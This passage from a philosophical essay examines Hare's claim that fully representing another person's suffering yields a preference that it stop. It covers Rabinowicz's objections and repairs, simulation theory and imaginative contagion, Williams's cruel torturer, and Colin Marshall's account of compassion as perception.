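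This proposal gives John and Mary their full weight, and it makes the imagined cases matter to the choice by treating them as possibly actual. But Hare wanted an account of moral reasoning without make-believe, and he did not adopt it. Persson himself saw that the veil conflicts with Hare's appeal to rationality, since rationality requires people to use all the relevant information they have and the veil requires them to set some of it aside. Rabinowicz also doubts that anyone can deliberate about doing something to a person while pretending that he might be that person.

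The veil would hide from Ruth the fact that she is not the one with the migraine. She could represent Tom's pain perfectly and still know this. If she has to pretend not to know it before his pain can count against her music, then the pretence makes his pain count, rather than her representation of it.

### Changing as little as possible

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a different repair in 1996, borrowed from theories of belief revision. A common principle in those theories is that people who must change their beliefs should change them as little as possible. Rabinowicz's preferences about cycling in the three cases can be written (+4, −3, −2). A moral judgement requires the same number in all three places, so he should choose the uniform set of preferences nearest to his current one.

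They measure nearness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each place. If Rabinowicz changed every preference to +4, he would leave the first alone but move the others by 7 and 6, and the squares would add up to 85. Changing them all to −1/3 would give the smallest possible sum, less than 29. The nearest uniform preference is always the average, so its sign always matches the utilitarian's verdict.

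Other measures of distance give different results. If one adds up the absolute differences rather than their squares, the nearest uniform preference in a three-person case is the middle value. In Rabinowicz's example of (+6, 0, −3), that value is 0, and it would stay 0 however large the first number became. If one person is in agony at −100 while two others mildly enjoy the music at +1, the middle value is +1, so the music continues, and it would continue if the agony were ten times worse. With only Ruth and Tom, this measure gives no single answer, because every value from +4 to −6 is equally near.

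One could also minimize the largest single difference. In the case of the two students this gives +1/2, halfway between the two extremes, and Rabinowicz may cycle after all. It is hard to see how the meaning of "ought" could determine which measure he should use. He admits that the Euclidean measure is puzzling in another way. It squares the differences, which gives extra weight to large departures from what any one person wants. That looks like a concern for fairness, yet the measure gives the utilitarian answer, and utilitarians care about the total, not how fairly it is distributed.

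Rabinowicz is also unsure why people should change their preferences as little as possible. Someone who gives up a belief stops believing something she takes to be true, which is a kind of loss. Giving up a preference involves no such loss, unless preferences are really beliefs about what is valuable. He suggests that the reason might be to save mental effort, since large changes may be harder to make than small ones. But if Ruth wants to save effort, she can save even more by not making a moral judgement.

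### Extending every preference at once

The philosopher Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz that he could keep Hare's idea of extending preferences but extend them all at once. Rabinowicz then has preferences of +4, −3 and −2 about the actual case, and the same three about the case where he is John and the case where he is Mary. Within each case, the three preferences are now about the same thing, so they conflict. He adds them up, gets −1 in each case, and takes the car.

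To do this, he has to accept several moral judgements that favour different actions. He ought to cycle in so far as he would enjoy it, and he ought not to in so far as John would mind. Such *pro tanto* judgements are not odd, but Rabinowicz thinks that Hare never considered them. Hare did allow for *prima facie* judgements, but those may turn out not to apply to the case at all, whereas a *pro tanto* judgement still holds when others outweigh it.

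Rabinowicz thinks Elstein's repair is closer to Hare than his own and somewhat less question-begging, but he doesn't know how to justify its main step. Someone who wants to reach a moral verdict must reach a universal one, but it doesn't follow that they must first make each of their separate preferences universal.

This step makes a large difference to whether Ruth comes to care about Tom's actual pain. In the slight headache example, her preference is +4 and his is −3. If she changes her preferences as little as possible, she ends up with +1/2 in both cases and has no wish for his relief. Behind Persson's veil she also decides to play, and once she stops pretending, her −3 still concerns only the imagined case. With Elstein's repair, she has both +4 and −3 about the actual evening. She plays on, but part of her wants the music to stop because of Tom's headache, which is roughly what people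 mean when they say they regret disturbing somebody. Only Elstein's repair reliably gives her a preference about Tom, even when his preference is outweighed, but its main step lacks a justification.

All these methods except Persson's also rely on Hare's view that to prescribe something is simply to prefer it. Rabinowicz calls this a rather simplistic view of mental life, and cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguishes desires from intentions. If accepting "Let the music stop" differs from wanting it to stop, Ruth could make her prescriptions uniform without changing what she wants.

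### Changing places or changing perspective

Zeno Vendler, a philosopher of language, argued in 1988 that none of these repairs is needed, because there is only one situation. In his view, when Ruth imagines being exactly like Tom, she imagines the experiences that Tom is having, and so she represents *his* experiences. She doesn't move anything of herself into his body, because "I" has no content of its own that she could move. Vendler says of such exercises, "I merely switch perspectives on it", where "it" is the world as it already is.

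If he is right, Ruth's −6 is about the music actually coming through Tom's wall, and it conflicts directly with her +4 without any need for universalizability. Even someone who never made a moral judgement would have a preference against the actual pain as soon as she fully represented it. This is the closest Hare's argument comes to showing that fully representing suffering is enough to make someone prefer that it stop.

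Hare rejected the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports that he insisted he might be Napoleon, and that a world in which he was Napoleon would differ from this one, though not in its universal properties. He thought he could also consider situations in which he was a stove or a tree, although this would be idle, since he couldn't care what happened to him there. The entry suggests that Hare would have shown more of his usual common sense if he had spoken only of imagining what it was like to be Napoleon, which might be enough to give someone mixed feelings about Waterloo. But Hare needed a situation that he could be in, so that a prescription about all men like Napoleon would also apply to him.

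Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view attractive but thinks it creates a worse problem. Ruth was supposed to acquire Tom's aversion out of concern for herself, but an empty point of view contains no self for her to be concerned about. The self she cares about is presumably a particular woman, and when Ruth switches to Tom's perspective, that woman is still on the other side of the wall from him.

Without self-concern, the conditional reflection principle no longer applies. Ruth can view the evening from her own perspective, in which somebody wants the music on, and from that of Tom, the man next door, in which somebody wants it off, but only the first preference is hers. Her self-concern gives her a reason to care about the imagined sufferer only if that sufferer is Ruth herself, so she needs some other reason to care about Tom.

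One could reply that Ruth simply minds pain, whatever perspective she views it from. That may well be true, but then she already cares about Tom's pain, and Hare's argument was supposed to show how she comes to care.

### What Ruth could not be

It may also be impossible for Ruth to be in Tom's position. Adler (2014) raises this objection in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* against Harsanyi, who wanted to compare how well off different people are by asking an observer to imagine being in each person's position. Adler's example is Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to choose between Cleopatra's life and Shakespeare's. It seems that Sue could not have been born in the first century BC, because anybody born then would have been a different person. Philosophers disagree about which attributes are essential to people, but Adler thinks some surely are. If so, Harsanyi is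 asking Sue to rank two impossible states of affairs.

Ruth could leave out the attributes that she could not have had and imagine the rest. This seems promising for a migraine, since she could obviously have had one. But Hare wants her to imagine having Tom's whole psychology too, and Adler notes that a person's memories and experiences may be essential to who they are. If so, Ruth can only imagine herself with a migraine, which she may find easier or harder to bear than Tom does. Her preference might be −3 or −9 where his is −6.

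Sue could also think "I am Cleopatra" without thinking "Sue Dean is Cleopatra", much as an actor does when he becomes absorbed in a part. Adler agrees that people can do this, but he points out that their preferences about fiction are a poor guide to their preferences about life. Sue might rather live a long, uneventful life as an accountant than the life of an addict who is killed in the street just as she resolves to recover. But she might prefer the addict's life as a story because it is more dramatic.

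Adler's solution is to replace empathy with sympathy, meaning care and concern for the other person. The observer asks what she would want for Cleopatra if she cared about her, so she doesn't have to imagine being Cleopatra. This avoids the difficulty about identity and works well enough for Adler's purpose, which is to compare how well off people are. But Hare couldn't use it to explain why Ruth should care about Tom, because it presupposes that she does.

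### The amoralist

Every route from the imagined case to the actual one, except Vendler's, depends on Ruth wanting to make a moral judgement. Hare allowed that she need not want to. According to Lebon, Hare's position in chapter 10 of *Moral Thinking* is that the logic of moral words binds only people who choose to use them. Ruth can refuse to use words like "ought". She can also use them only to express indifference, by saying it is not the case that she ought to turn the music off. To be consistent, she must then say the same about the case where she is Tom. She would hate the noise there, but she can accept that nobody would have a duty to spare her.

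Hare couldn't easily rule out this escape because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it allows him to keep holding that no statement of fact entails an "ought". However much Ruth knows about Tom, she remains free not to make a moral judgment about him.

In chapter 11 Hare argued that amoralism is imprudent. Lebon finds this surprising at first. From a selfish point of view, the best arrangement would seem to be one where everybody else is moral and I am not, followed by one where everybody is moral, with general selfishness last. So as long as my selfishness doesn't spread, I seem to do better without morality. But Lebon considers several ways in which morality and self-interest might be closer than they first appear. He doesn't take Hare to be claiming that the right act always benefits the person who does it, which would be wildly implausible.

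The most obvious selfish reasons to relieve someone's suffering come from laws and social pressure. If Ruth's landlord evicts noisy tenants, she has a reason to turn the music down. But a law that stops a thief may not stop someone who merely hurts people's feelings, and sometimes these pressures conflict with morality. Lebon mentions a case of Hare's own, in which morality may require us not to keep suffering people alive against their wishes, while society gives us reasons to keep them alive. Ruth may also be fond of Tom and so want his relief herself. But her wish may not be as strong as his, or even for the same thing. Parents who care about their children, for example, often want them to do something other than what the children want.

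Even a successful argument from prudence would not support Hare's claim about suffering. It would give Ruth a reason to become someone who makes moral judgements, but that reason would concern how her own life goes, and she would have it even if Tom had never had a migraine. As Lebon says of the thief, someone who does the right thing to avoid punishment hasn't done it because he took other people's preferences into account.

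An amoralist can therefore fully satisfy the conditional reflection principle. She can know exactly what Tom's migraine is like, dread it for the case where she is Tom, and still turn her music up. If she agrees to make moral judgements, Hare's argument may lead her to want Tom's actual pain to stop, but her love of the music, or the pleasure of enough other listeners, can outweigh that wish.

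## Representing a desire without having it

The amoralist accepts Hare's conditional reflection principle but declines to make a moral judgement. A more basic objection to Hare is that this principle is false. On this view, Ruth can fully represent Tom's wish for silence, including what it is like to have it, without having a matching preference of her own, even about the imagined case in which she is Tom.

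### What "fully" includes

Whether someone can represent a desire without having it depends on whether "fully representing" a pain already includes being moved by it. If it does, Hare's claim is true by definition. Anyone who isn't moved by Tom's migraine doesn't count as fully representing it, so nobody can use the claim to predict how Ruth will react once she has learned everything about his evening. If full representation is only a complete and accurate grasp of the pain, including what it is like, then Hare is claiming that such a grasp brings with it a preference that the pain stop, which would be worth knowing but needs evidence.

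Hare's remark about the whip draws on both versions. It is persuasive because most people who really picture a whipping do shrink from it, which is an observation about people. But Hare doesn't let any observation count against the remark.

Hare's answer, that he meant "know" in the sense that moral thinking demands, makes his claim true by definition, but ordinary speech gives it some support. If someone tells a man who keeps cancelling visits to his mother that he has no idea how lonely she is, he may truthfully reply that she describes it to him on the phone every night. But the speaker meant the kind of knowledge that would have led him to visit her.

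Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), replies that moral thinking "demands no sense of 'know' except knowledge", and that people can use any knowledge it relies on to act against morality. A nurse who knows exactly where a patient hurts can avoid the spot, but someone who wanted to hurt him could use the same information to do so.

Williams seems right to me, because Hare's answer leaves the dilemma unresolved. It separates ordinary knowledge from knowledge that includes being moved, and one can still ask whether the first brings the second. It also weakens Hare's argument against the amoralist, who has no use for a sense of "know" that only moral thinking demands. She can know about Tom's migraine in the ordinary sense without acquiring even the preference about the imagined case.

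Hare could avoid the dilemma if representing a want from the inside required having it. His principle would then follow from how people understand one another, so it would be more than a definition. One theory in the philosophy of mind seems at first to support this requirement.

### Borrowing one's own machinery

Simulation theory concerns how people work out what others think, want and will do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains, one school holds that people rely on a tacit theory of psychology, which might include generalizations such as "people with headaches avoid noise". In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed simulation theory instead, arguing that people use their own minds as models of other minds. Alvin Goldman later became an influential defender of this view.

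Suppose Ruth wants to predict what Tom will do about the music. According to simulation theory, she goes through something like the following steps.

1. She creates pretend inputs. She imagines having a throbbing head, believing that the noise comes from next door, and wanting silence. As far as she can, she sets aside her own love of the music.
2. She feeds these inputs into the machinery with which she makes her own decisions.
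3. The machinery produces a pretend decision to bang on the wall.
4. She attributes the decision to Tom and expects a bang. She doesn't bang on the wall herself.

In the encyclopedia's example, Frank is outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one there, so he decides to go in and does. Someone who imagines having Frank's desire and belief reaches an imagined decision to go in, and stays where he is. Both use the same kind of mental machinery, but the second person runs his "offline", so its output doesn't have its usual effect on what he does. People sometimes call this a kind of empathy, but according to the entry, the word used this way implies no sympathy or benevolence.

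Simulation theory, if correct, gives Hare part of what he needs, because Ruth can then represent Tom's wish by producing a state that resembles a wish, not just by believing that he has one. Roelofs (2021), in *Longings in Limbo*, compares this with imagining a colour. I can imagine *that* I am seeing green without picturing anything, but if I imagine *seeing* green, my imagining has a visual quality. Similarly, by recreating Tom's wish, Ruth can grasp some of its urgency, which she could not get from the number in his note.

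The problem for Hare is the fourth step. Roelofs describes a chess player who tries to see the board as his opponent sees it. To do this properly, he has to recreate her desire to win, and therefore her desire that he lose. Yet he still doesn't want to lose. When he spots a winning move for her, he may imagine being pleased, but he actually feels dismay. Simulating her desire helps him understand her, and he uses what he learns to beat her.

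A follower of Hare could say that the player does acquire a preference, namely that his opponent's side should win in the case where he is the opponent. Perhaps he does, if someone asks him. But he doesn't need that preference to know what she wants, because he already knows it from simulating her desire. He may never have considered whether he cares who wins an imaginary game in which he is her.

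Adopting every desire we simulate would also be a bad idea. Kind (2011), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire*, quotes the philosopher Gregory Currie, who argues that imagining can't involve "really taking on a new desire". Desires lead to actions, so someone who acquired the desires appropriate to an imaginary situation might do something dangerous in the real one. Williams makes a related point about the World Agent, his name for an imaginary being who takes on everyone's preferences as its own. He says that anyone with such conflicting aims would be "in bad shape", and that the collection makes sense only as the preferences of different people. So when Ruth attributes the wish for silence to Tom, she isn't leaving her representation of it unfinished, because representing it correctly includes knowing whose wish it is.

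Kind doubts that imagination involves a special class of pretend desires. She gives the example of watching *Peter Pan* with her four-year-old son, when they both want Tinker Bell to live. Only her son thinks Tinker Bell is real, but Kind sees no reason to deny that her own desire is an ordinary one. She doesn't try to rescue anyone in the play because desires normally lead to action only together with beliefs, and she doesn't really believe the characters are in danger.

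If the same is true of Ruth, Hare can say that she has a real desire about the imagined evening, and he can easily explain why she doesn't act on it, since she doesn't believe that she is Tom. But Kind has already sided with Tinker Bell, whereas the chess player hasn't sided with his opponent, so it is much less natural to say that he really wants what she wants. Kind's account therefore fits Hare's principle best when a person doesn't object to the desire she imagines, and even then it covers only the imagined case.

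### When imagined desires leak

Roelofs argues that an imagined state loses only part of its usual role, mainly the part subject to strict standards. A simulated desire can therefore still affect the rest of a person's mind, though the word "offline" may suggest that it is sealed off. If I picture my cat, I don't conclude that the cat is in front of me, but picturing it can still remind me to feed it.

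Desires are subject to fewer standards than beliefs are, so pretend desires can be closer to real ones than pretend beliefs are to real beliefs. Roelofs thinks that many desires fall between pretend and real, and that having such desires is rational as long as people act and reason as they should. In *Without pretense*, Tooming goes further and questions whether pretend desires are a separate kind.

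There is also evidence that imagining something can affect people afterwards, an effect the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls imaginative contagion. *Infectious Imagination* cites older experiments in which people who pretended to publicly state the opposite of what they believed then shifted their attitudes towards that view. In the studies in *Imagine Before You Decide*, people who imagined experiencing one of two options became more likely to choose it, whether the options were real snacks or online videos. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Your brain on imagination* describes a study in which imagined encounters with people changed participants' preferences about them.

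A defender of Hare could argue that if Ruth simulates Tom's aversion with the machinery that produces her own aversions, some of it may stay with her after she stops. And if there is no sharp line between pretend desires and real ones, Hare's critics can't simply assert that the aversion in her simulation isn't hers. Roelofs also remarks that imagining someone's perspective may motivate us to help them. So people who represent suffering vividly and at length may well tend to end up with some wish that it stop.

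That claim is reasonable, but it needs evidence, and the evidence so far supports less than Hare wanted. The people who chose their snacks were imagining their own future experiences, not a stranger's. A tendency also has exceptions, unlike a conceptual truth. Nothing in these findings suggests that the desire Ruth keeps would be as strong as Tom's.

*The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* divides simulation into accuracy, which depends on correcting for one's own point of view, and the extent to which one takes on the other person's thoughts and feelings. Different tasks may call for different amounts of each, so a person could represent another person's state very accurately while taking on little of it.

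Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation, also argue that imagined decision-making "does not operate in isolation from the subject's real beliefs and desires". They use this to support the view that a single mechanism handles real and imagined decisions. This interaction helps Hare in one way, but a person's real desires can also distort the simulation. Ruth's love of loud music may affect her simulation of Tom and make his evening seem more bearable than it is.

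Even if contagion is what makes people care about suffering, it can also make them care less, because it does not favour good desires over bad ones. Fisher (2023) describes contagion as acquiring attitudes from imagination without taking them to be fitting, and suggests that it works either through habits of thought that outlast the imagining or through priming, in which exposure to an attitude influences one's own. An actor who spends a year playing a sadist could pick up some of the sadist's attitudes in the same way that Ruth picks up Tom's.

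Even when someone who represents another's aversion to pain comes to feel some aversion herself, it may not concern the sufferer. *The practical other* gives the example of someone walking through a dark park who imagines that a sinister figure is following her. She will plausibly tend to speed up, but for her own sake. Similarly, after imagining Tom's migraine for ten minutes, Ruth might dim her lights or take an aspirin. She might also find the music grating and turn it off, which would help Tom. But if she only wants it to stop grating on her, she could equally well put on a different record at the same volume.

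### The torturer

Some people understand another person's suffering and want more of it, so Hare's critics don't need to rely on the example of chess players, who want only to win a game.

Williams considers the opposite kind of person, a humane one who sees someone in a fire, and says that four things are true of that person.

1. I know how it is for him, and that he wants help.
2. I know that I would want help if I were in that situation.
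3. I now prefer that I be helped in such situations.
4. I want to help him.

Hare's theory links these closely. The first and second are equivalent, because Hare asks me to imagine being exactly like the other person. I can't know the second unless the third is true. I have a humane disposition if I give such preferences their proper weight against my own convenience. Williams thinks that these links can't all hold. He points out that people don't treat even the first two as equivalent in ordinary life, and that much comedy comes from confusing them. For example, a host who hates being hot may open all the windows for a guest who is shivering.

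According to Williams, knowing that someone is suffering makes humane people want to help because of their disposition. Someone with a different disposition could have the same knowledge without wanting to help. He says that sadistic or cruel people have much the same insight into others' feelings as sympathetic people do, and that this insight is one way they differ from brutal or indifferent people.

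A brutal torturer might just turn the wheel of the rack as far as it goes, but a cruel and skilful one needs to know what the prisoner is feeling, whether he dreads the next turn more than he minds the last, and when a pause would give him hope. Misjudging any of this would make the torturer worse at his job, so he has as much reason as any doctor to represent the prisoner's pain accurately.

A torturer who wants only a confession may predict what the prisoner will do without ever representing what the pain is like, since he could work from a table of prisoners' reactions. But a cruel man's enjoyment depends on the pain itself and not just on its effects. If he learned that the prisoner had secretly taken a painkiller and was acting, he would feel cheated, even if the screams sounded the same.

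Williams's cruel person has no preference for helping, not even one that his pleasure outweighs. A defender of Hare might suggest that the torturer does want the pain to stop, but wants even more to enjoy it. It is hard to prove that somebody lacks a desire, since people don't always feel the ones they have. In Roelofs's example, someone wants more than anything to finish a PhD, but while her friends play a noisy board game in the next room, all her feelings come from her wish to join them. She still stays at her desk and keeps reminding herself of the PhD. The torturer's supposed wish to help doesn't show in his actions or in any regret, and it doesn't spoil his pleasure, so nobody would think he had it unless they already accepted that he must.

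On the actual-case reading of Hare's claim, anyone who fully represents another's suffering has some preference that it stop. But a torturer who thoroughly knows his prisoner's pain and has no such preference seems coherent. How well actual sadists understand their victims is an empirical question, but if Hare's claim is conceptual, the mere possibility of such a torturer is enough to refute this reading.

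The torturer isn't a counterexample to the imagined-case reading, however. Asked what he would want if he were the prisoner, he can answer without hesitation that he would want the rack stopped. He may even shudder, because he knows better than most people what a rack does. The first three statements on Williams's list can be true of him while the fourth is false. To get from the third to the fourth, Hare would again need universalizability, which a torturer can ignore if he makes no moral judgements.

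### One's own pain at a distance

Testing the imagined-case reading requires someone who knows a pain well but doesn't now have an equally strong preference about undergoing it. People's own lives provide many examples, and these are fairer to Hare than the case of Ruth and Tom because nobody has to imagine being someone else.

Williams gives the example of a house fire. I know that if my house caught fire, I would want with the greatest possible intensity to get my family and myself out, and I would think of hardly anything else. I also have a preference about this now, so I make sure we could get out. But Williams says that my present preference is in no sense as strong as the one I would have in the fire, and that it would be irrational if it were, partly because a fire is unlikely.

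A defender can reply that Williams confuses the strength of a preference with its effect on present choices. Suppose that if there were a fire, my desire to escape would have strength 1,000, and the chance of a fire this year is 1 in 1,000. On the usual way of weighing risks, preparations that would guarantee our escape are worth 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 to me now. My preference that we escape if there is a fire could still have strength 1,000, even though it has a weight of only 1 in my choices now.

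This reply seems fair, but it doesn't help much with Tom. The chance that Ruth will be exactly Tom is zero, so by the same calculation her aversion to his migraine should have no effect on what she does. Williams allows that Hare didn't mean probability to count in the role-reversal argument, but he thinks equal strength is even less plausible if probability is left out.

Past pain is certain to have happened, so probability can't explain why people mind it less. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, Hare thought that memory lets people represent their own past preferences with confidence. Suppose Ruth had a tooth extracted a year ago. She can recall the pressure, the noise and how badly she wanted it to stop. Yet she may tell the story cheerfully at dinner and feel only a mild wish that it had hurt less.

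People can have desires about the past. Kind borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which someone driving to the airport to meet a friend wants the friend's plane to have left on time. The driver cares about this even though it is already settled. So Ruth could want, with strength 6 or more, that her extraction had been painless, but on most days she doesn't.

Hare can say that Ruth still has a strong preference about being back in the chair, and she would certainly have one if she thought she was going back. But then her case resembles the torturer's, because her strong preference is about an imagined extraction. She has hardly any preference about the actual one, even though she was the patient.

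Future pain is a harder test for Hare because people can still do something about it. He thought that people represent their future experiences by combining memory with the assumption that similar conditions will produce similar experiences. A man might remember the night he had a kidney stone as the worst of his life. His doctor tells him that he will have another in twenty years unless he drinks more water. He believes her and expects it to feel the same, but he doesn't drink the glass of water on the table because he can't be bothered to get up.

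In Hare's terms, the man can predict a strong "then-for-then" preference, which he will have in twenty years about what is happening to him then. But he has only a weak "now-for-then" preference, which he has today about that time. Hare could call him imprudent. But if someone can be imprudent while fully knowing what the stone will be like, then such knowledge doesn't guarantee an equal preference. If that isn't possible, then nobody can be imprudent about a pain he fully understands, and Hare has returned to a definition of "fully" that excludes every counterexample.

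These cases count more against Hare's claim about the strength of the preference than against his claim about its direction. The man wants to avoid the stone, other things being equal. He might fetch the water if he spent five minutes remembering that night, and a follower of Hare could reasonably say that he hadn't been thinking about it properly before. But as long as his wish is weaker than the one he will have in twenty years, Hare's principle doesn't hold for him.

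### Looking away

Suppose nevertheless that Ruth imagines Tom's migraine so well that she becomes distressed, and she wants her distress to stop. She can stop it by turning off the music, if knowing that Tom feels better makes her feel better too. But she can also stop it by thinking about something else.

Roelofs describes a surgeon who does something similar for good reasons. Before an operation, she is acutely aware of the patient as a vulnerable human being, which makes it harder to cut into him. So she puts those feelings aside and attends to his body as a physical structure. Roelofs points out that the surgeon still wants the patient to be healthy and safe just as much as before. She has changed only what she attends to and how.

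The surgeon operates because she wants what is good for the patient, and that wish doesn't depend on her being upset. Ruth may have no such wish. If she is moved only by her own distress, she has no motive to help Tom once she stops thinking about him, and turning the music up might be the quickest way to forget him.

The two motives differ in what would satisfy them. If Ruth wants Tom's pain to stop, her desire is satisfied when it stops, even if she never hears about it, whereas if she wants to stop feeling bad about Tom, forgetting him is enough, even if he is still in pain. Either desire may lead her to turn the music off when she can't stop thinking about him, so that action alone doesn't show which one she has. Her motive becomes clearer when she has an easy way to stop thinking about him.

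Hare could reply that his principle applies only while Ruth is representing the pain, so she isn't a counterexample once she has looked away. He could add that a rational person must keep the relevant facts in view when making a moral judgement. But her distress gives her no reason to do that, and some reason not to. If she keeps thinking about Tom although it upsets her, she must want something besides her own relief, such as to judge fairly or to see him get better.

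## Compassion as a way of perceiving pain

Hare used an imagined case and the word "ought" to try to get from knowing about Tom's pain to wanting it to stop. Colin Marshall, a philosopher at the University of Washington, uses neither. In *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018), he argues that compassion is the capacity with which people perceive the pains, pleasures and desires of other creatures. If he is right, someone who feels nothing for Tom can know every fact about his migraine and still fail to perceive the pain.

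### The rose and the tip of the nose

Suppose that colours are real properties of things and that Mary can't see red. She may know that the rose in front of her is red because someone has told her, but she can't see its redness.

Suppose Mary can see colours, but only as far as the tip of her nose. When she looks at the rose, it appears colourless, but she sees red of exactly the same shade on her nose. She knows what that red looks like, and the rose is in plain view, but she still doesn't see the redness of the rose.

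Marshall says that Mary isn't "in touch" with the rose's redness. Being in touch with a property of an object requires three things:

1. The object has the property.
2. The object is present in the person's experience, so she isn't merely thinking about it.
3. Her experience of that object reveals the property to her.

Marshall also has to show that being in touch is worth something. Blanchard (2021), in *Colin Marshall, Compassionate Moral Realism*, describes Marshall's example of a sighted woman who knows a building well enough to pass a test on its layout and then goes blind. She keeps her knowledge but has lost something. Her hearing then improves until she can reliably infer where nearby objects are. Finally, she learns to use echoes so well that she seems to experience the space around her. Marshall thinks this last ability gives her something that no inference could. He calls it irreplaceable,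 like a friend. People can reasonably regret losing a friend even after making a new one.

Most people would probably rather have the echoes, but they might want them because the experience is pleasant or makes it easier to walk around. Marshall's argument works only if the echoes give the woman a better grasp of the world even when she learns no new facts from them. Someone who values perception mainly as a source of facts may not accept that they do.

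### The wombat in the trap

In Marshall's main example, Rahman and Rupert are out walking when they see a wombat struggling to free its injured leg from a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, and he wants to help. Rupert feels no pain and steps back to watch Rahman with cool curiosity. Both men know that the wombat is in pain, but Marshall claims that only Rahman is in touch with that pain.

Marshall bases this on a requirement he finds in the English philosopher John Locke, that an idea must resemble something in a thing to represent that thing as it is in itself. Locke thought that our ideas of shape meet this requirement because they resemble the shapes of bodies, whereas nothing in a body resembles our idea of red. In *Lockean Empathy*, Marshall argues that Locke could have said the same about empathy. A father's delight in his children's happiness resembles their happiness and is partly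 caused by it. Someone who delights in another person's pain is in a state that resembles nothing in that person.

Resemblance may even be easier to understand in empathy than in the perception of shape. The philosopher George Berkeley objected to Locke that an idea can only be like another idea, and it is odd to say that an experience of a square resembles a square. Marshall thinks this objection doesn't apply to empathy, because the wombat's pain and Rahman's are both states of mind.

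Marshall uses the command theory of pain, defended by the philosophers Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez, to connect resemblance to motivation. According to this theory, a pain in the foot is more like an order to change something there than a report of damage, which someone could receive without caring. Anyone who feels the pain feels a push to obey. As Blanchard explains Marshall's use of the theory, the wombat's pain and Rahman's compassion have the same content, "Stop this!", and in both cases "this" is the pain in the wombat's leg.

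The argument then goes as follows.

1. The wombat's pain includes a felt demand that something in its leg should change.
2. A person is in touch with that pain only if his experience of the wombat reveals this demand.
3. An experience reveals a property only by resembling it.
4. So anyone who is in touch with the wombat's pain feels a similar demand, directed at the wombat's leg.
5. If he functions well, meaning that he acts on his felt motives in proportion to their intensity, he will help unless other motives outweigh this one.

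Bollen and Marshall (2024), in *Empathy vs. Compassion*, give the example of Akhil, who has a headache and wants it to go away. If Berit feels compassion for him, she wants his headache to go away, not a real or imagined headache of her own. They distinguish this from emotional contagion, in which a person catches a feeling without directing it at anybody else. When Ruth imagines Tom's migraine and takes an aspirin herself, she shows only emotional contagion.

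### What Rupert is missing

Rupert need not be ignorant in any ordinary sense. Vasile notes in *Compassionate Moral Realism*, a review of the book, that Rupert could pass a test on both the moral and the physical facts of the situation. Marshall therefore isn't claiming that everyone who knows about a pain wants it to stop. His view allows Williams's torturer to know exactly what his prisoner is going through, as long as the torturer isn't in touch with the pain.

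This claim is narrower than Hare's, but it avoids two of Hare's problems. Rahman's aversion is to the pain of the actual wombat, so Marshall doesn't have to start from a hypothetical case in which Rahman is the wombat. The aversion also doesn't depend on Rahman making a moral judgement. If Marshall is right, even an amoralist who refuses to say "ought" can't be in touch with Tom's migraine without feeling some motivation to end it.

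Marshall can also answer the charge that he has made his claim true by definition better than Hare can. His definition of being in touch doesn't mention motivation, and people can be in touch with roses and buildings too. He derives the motivation from the nature of pain and the requirement of resemblance, and critics can dispute either.

Hare required Ruth's preference to be as strong as Tom's, whereas Marshall allows people to be more or less in touch with a pain. In an example that Blanchard finds plausible, two people are in touch with the same two headaches, one worse than the other, but only one person prefers to relieve the worse headache. Marshall says that this person is better in touch with the two headaches taken together. Only proportion matters in that example, so Ruth's feeling could be much milder than Tom's migraine, and too weak to make her turn the music off.

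### How much like a pain compassion has to be

Rahman's leg doesn't hurt, so his state differs from the wombat's. Vasile reports that, for Marshall, the main resemblance is that both states are unpleasant. She thinks this standard is too weak. Compassion for a person whose partner has died would then feel much like compassion for a child who misses a skiing competition because of a sprained ankle. Someone who had never grieved could feel compassion for the bereaved person without learning what grief is like. But if compassion had to match the other person's state closely, it would be doubtful whether people ever feel compassion.

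Marshall answers that resemblance comes in degrees. In *Lockean Empathy* he adds that Locke could not have demanded an exact match even for shapes, because Locke believed that bodies have much more complicated shapes than people can see. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect copy of the pain, but it doesn't settle how much resemblance is enough. An unpleasant feeling about somebody's situation also need not be compassion. In another of Vasile's examples, a person responds to someone's suffering with anger at how others have treated the sufferer. She suggests that Marshall might exclude the anger because it concerns the sufferer's situation and not the sufferer's state of mind.

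Vasile also doubts that a feeling can be a perception if it depends on working out the details, such as whom a grieving person has lost. Marshall defends Locke against a similar objection with Locke's example of a globe. The eye receives only a flat, shaded circle, but people see a globe because experience has taught them how round things look. If background knowledge doesn't prevent people from perceiving the globe, it is hard to see why Ruth's knowledge of migraines should prevent her from perceiving Tom's.

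Marshall also imagines a third man, Ruphurt, who looks at the wombat and feels excruciating pain in his own leg, exactly as if it were in the trap, though he knows that his leg is fine. Marshall concedes that Ruphurt's pain reveals more fully than Rahman's what the wombat feels. But he says that it doesn't put Ruphurt in touch with the wombat's pain, because Ruphurt's experience of the wombat doesn't reveal that pain. In this respect, Ruphurt is like Mary when she sees red on her nose.

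This raises the question of what makes Rahman's feeling an experience of the wombat's pain. A command such as "Get rid of that!" can't be true or false, so it is unclear how it could represent the wombat accurately. Marshall answers that the command can be part of a description, roughly of what one must do to heed the demands of the wombat's pain. But a critic can reply that Ruphurt may also have a description, because he may believe that the wombat's leg feels to the wombat like *this*, where "this" refers to the agony in his own leg. If a description is enough to connect Rahman's feeling to the wombat, it seems enough to connect Ruphurt's, even though Ruphurt may want only his own leg to stop hurting.

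But pain is directed at the body of whoever feels it. If Rahman's state resembled the wombat's in this respect too, it would move him to look after himself. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, raises a similar objection about someone who feels distress and looks away. She is averse to her own distress, just as the sufferer is averse to his. Bollen and Marshall say that compassion must match the other person's state except for objective differences between the two people, so Berit should experience the headache as Akhil's. This rule is sensible, but it treats self-directedness as a difference between people instead of as part of what pain is like.

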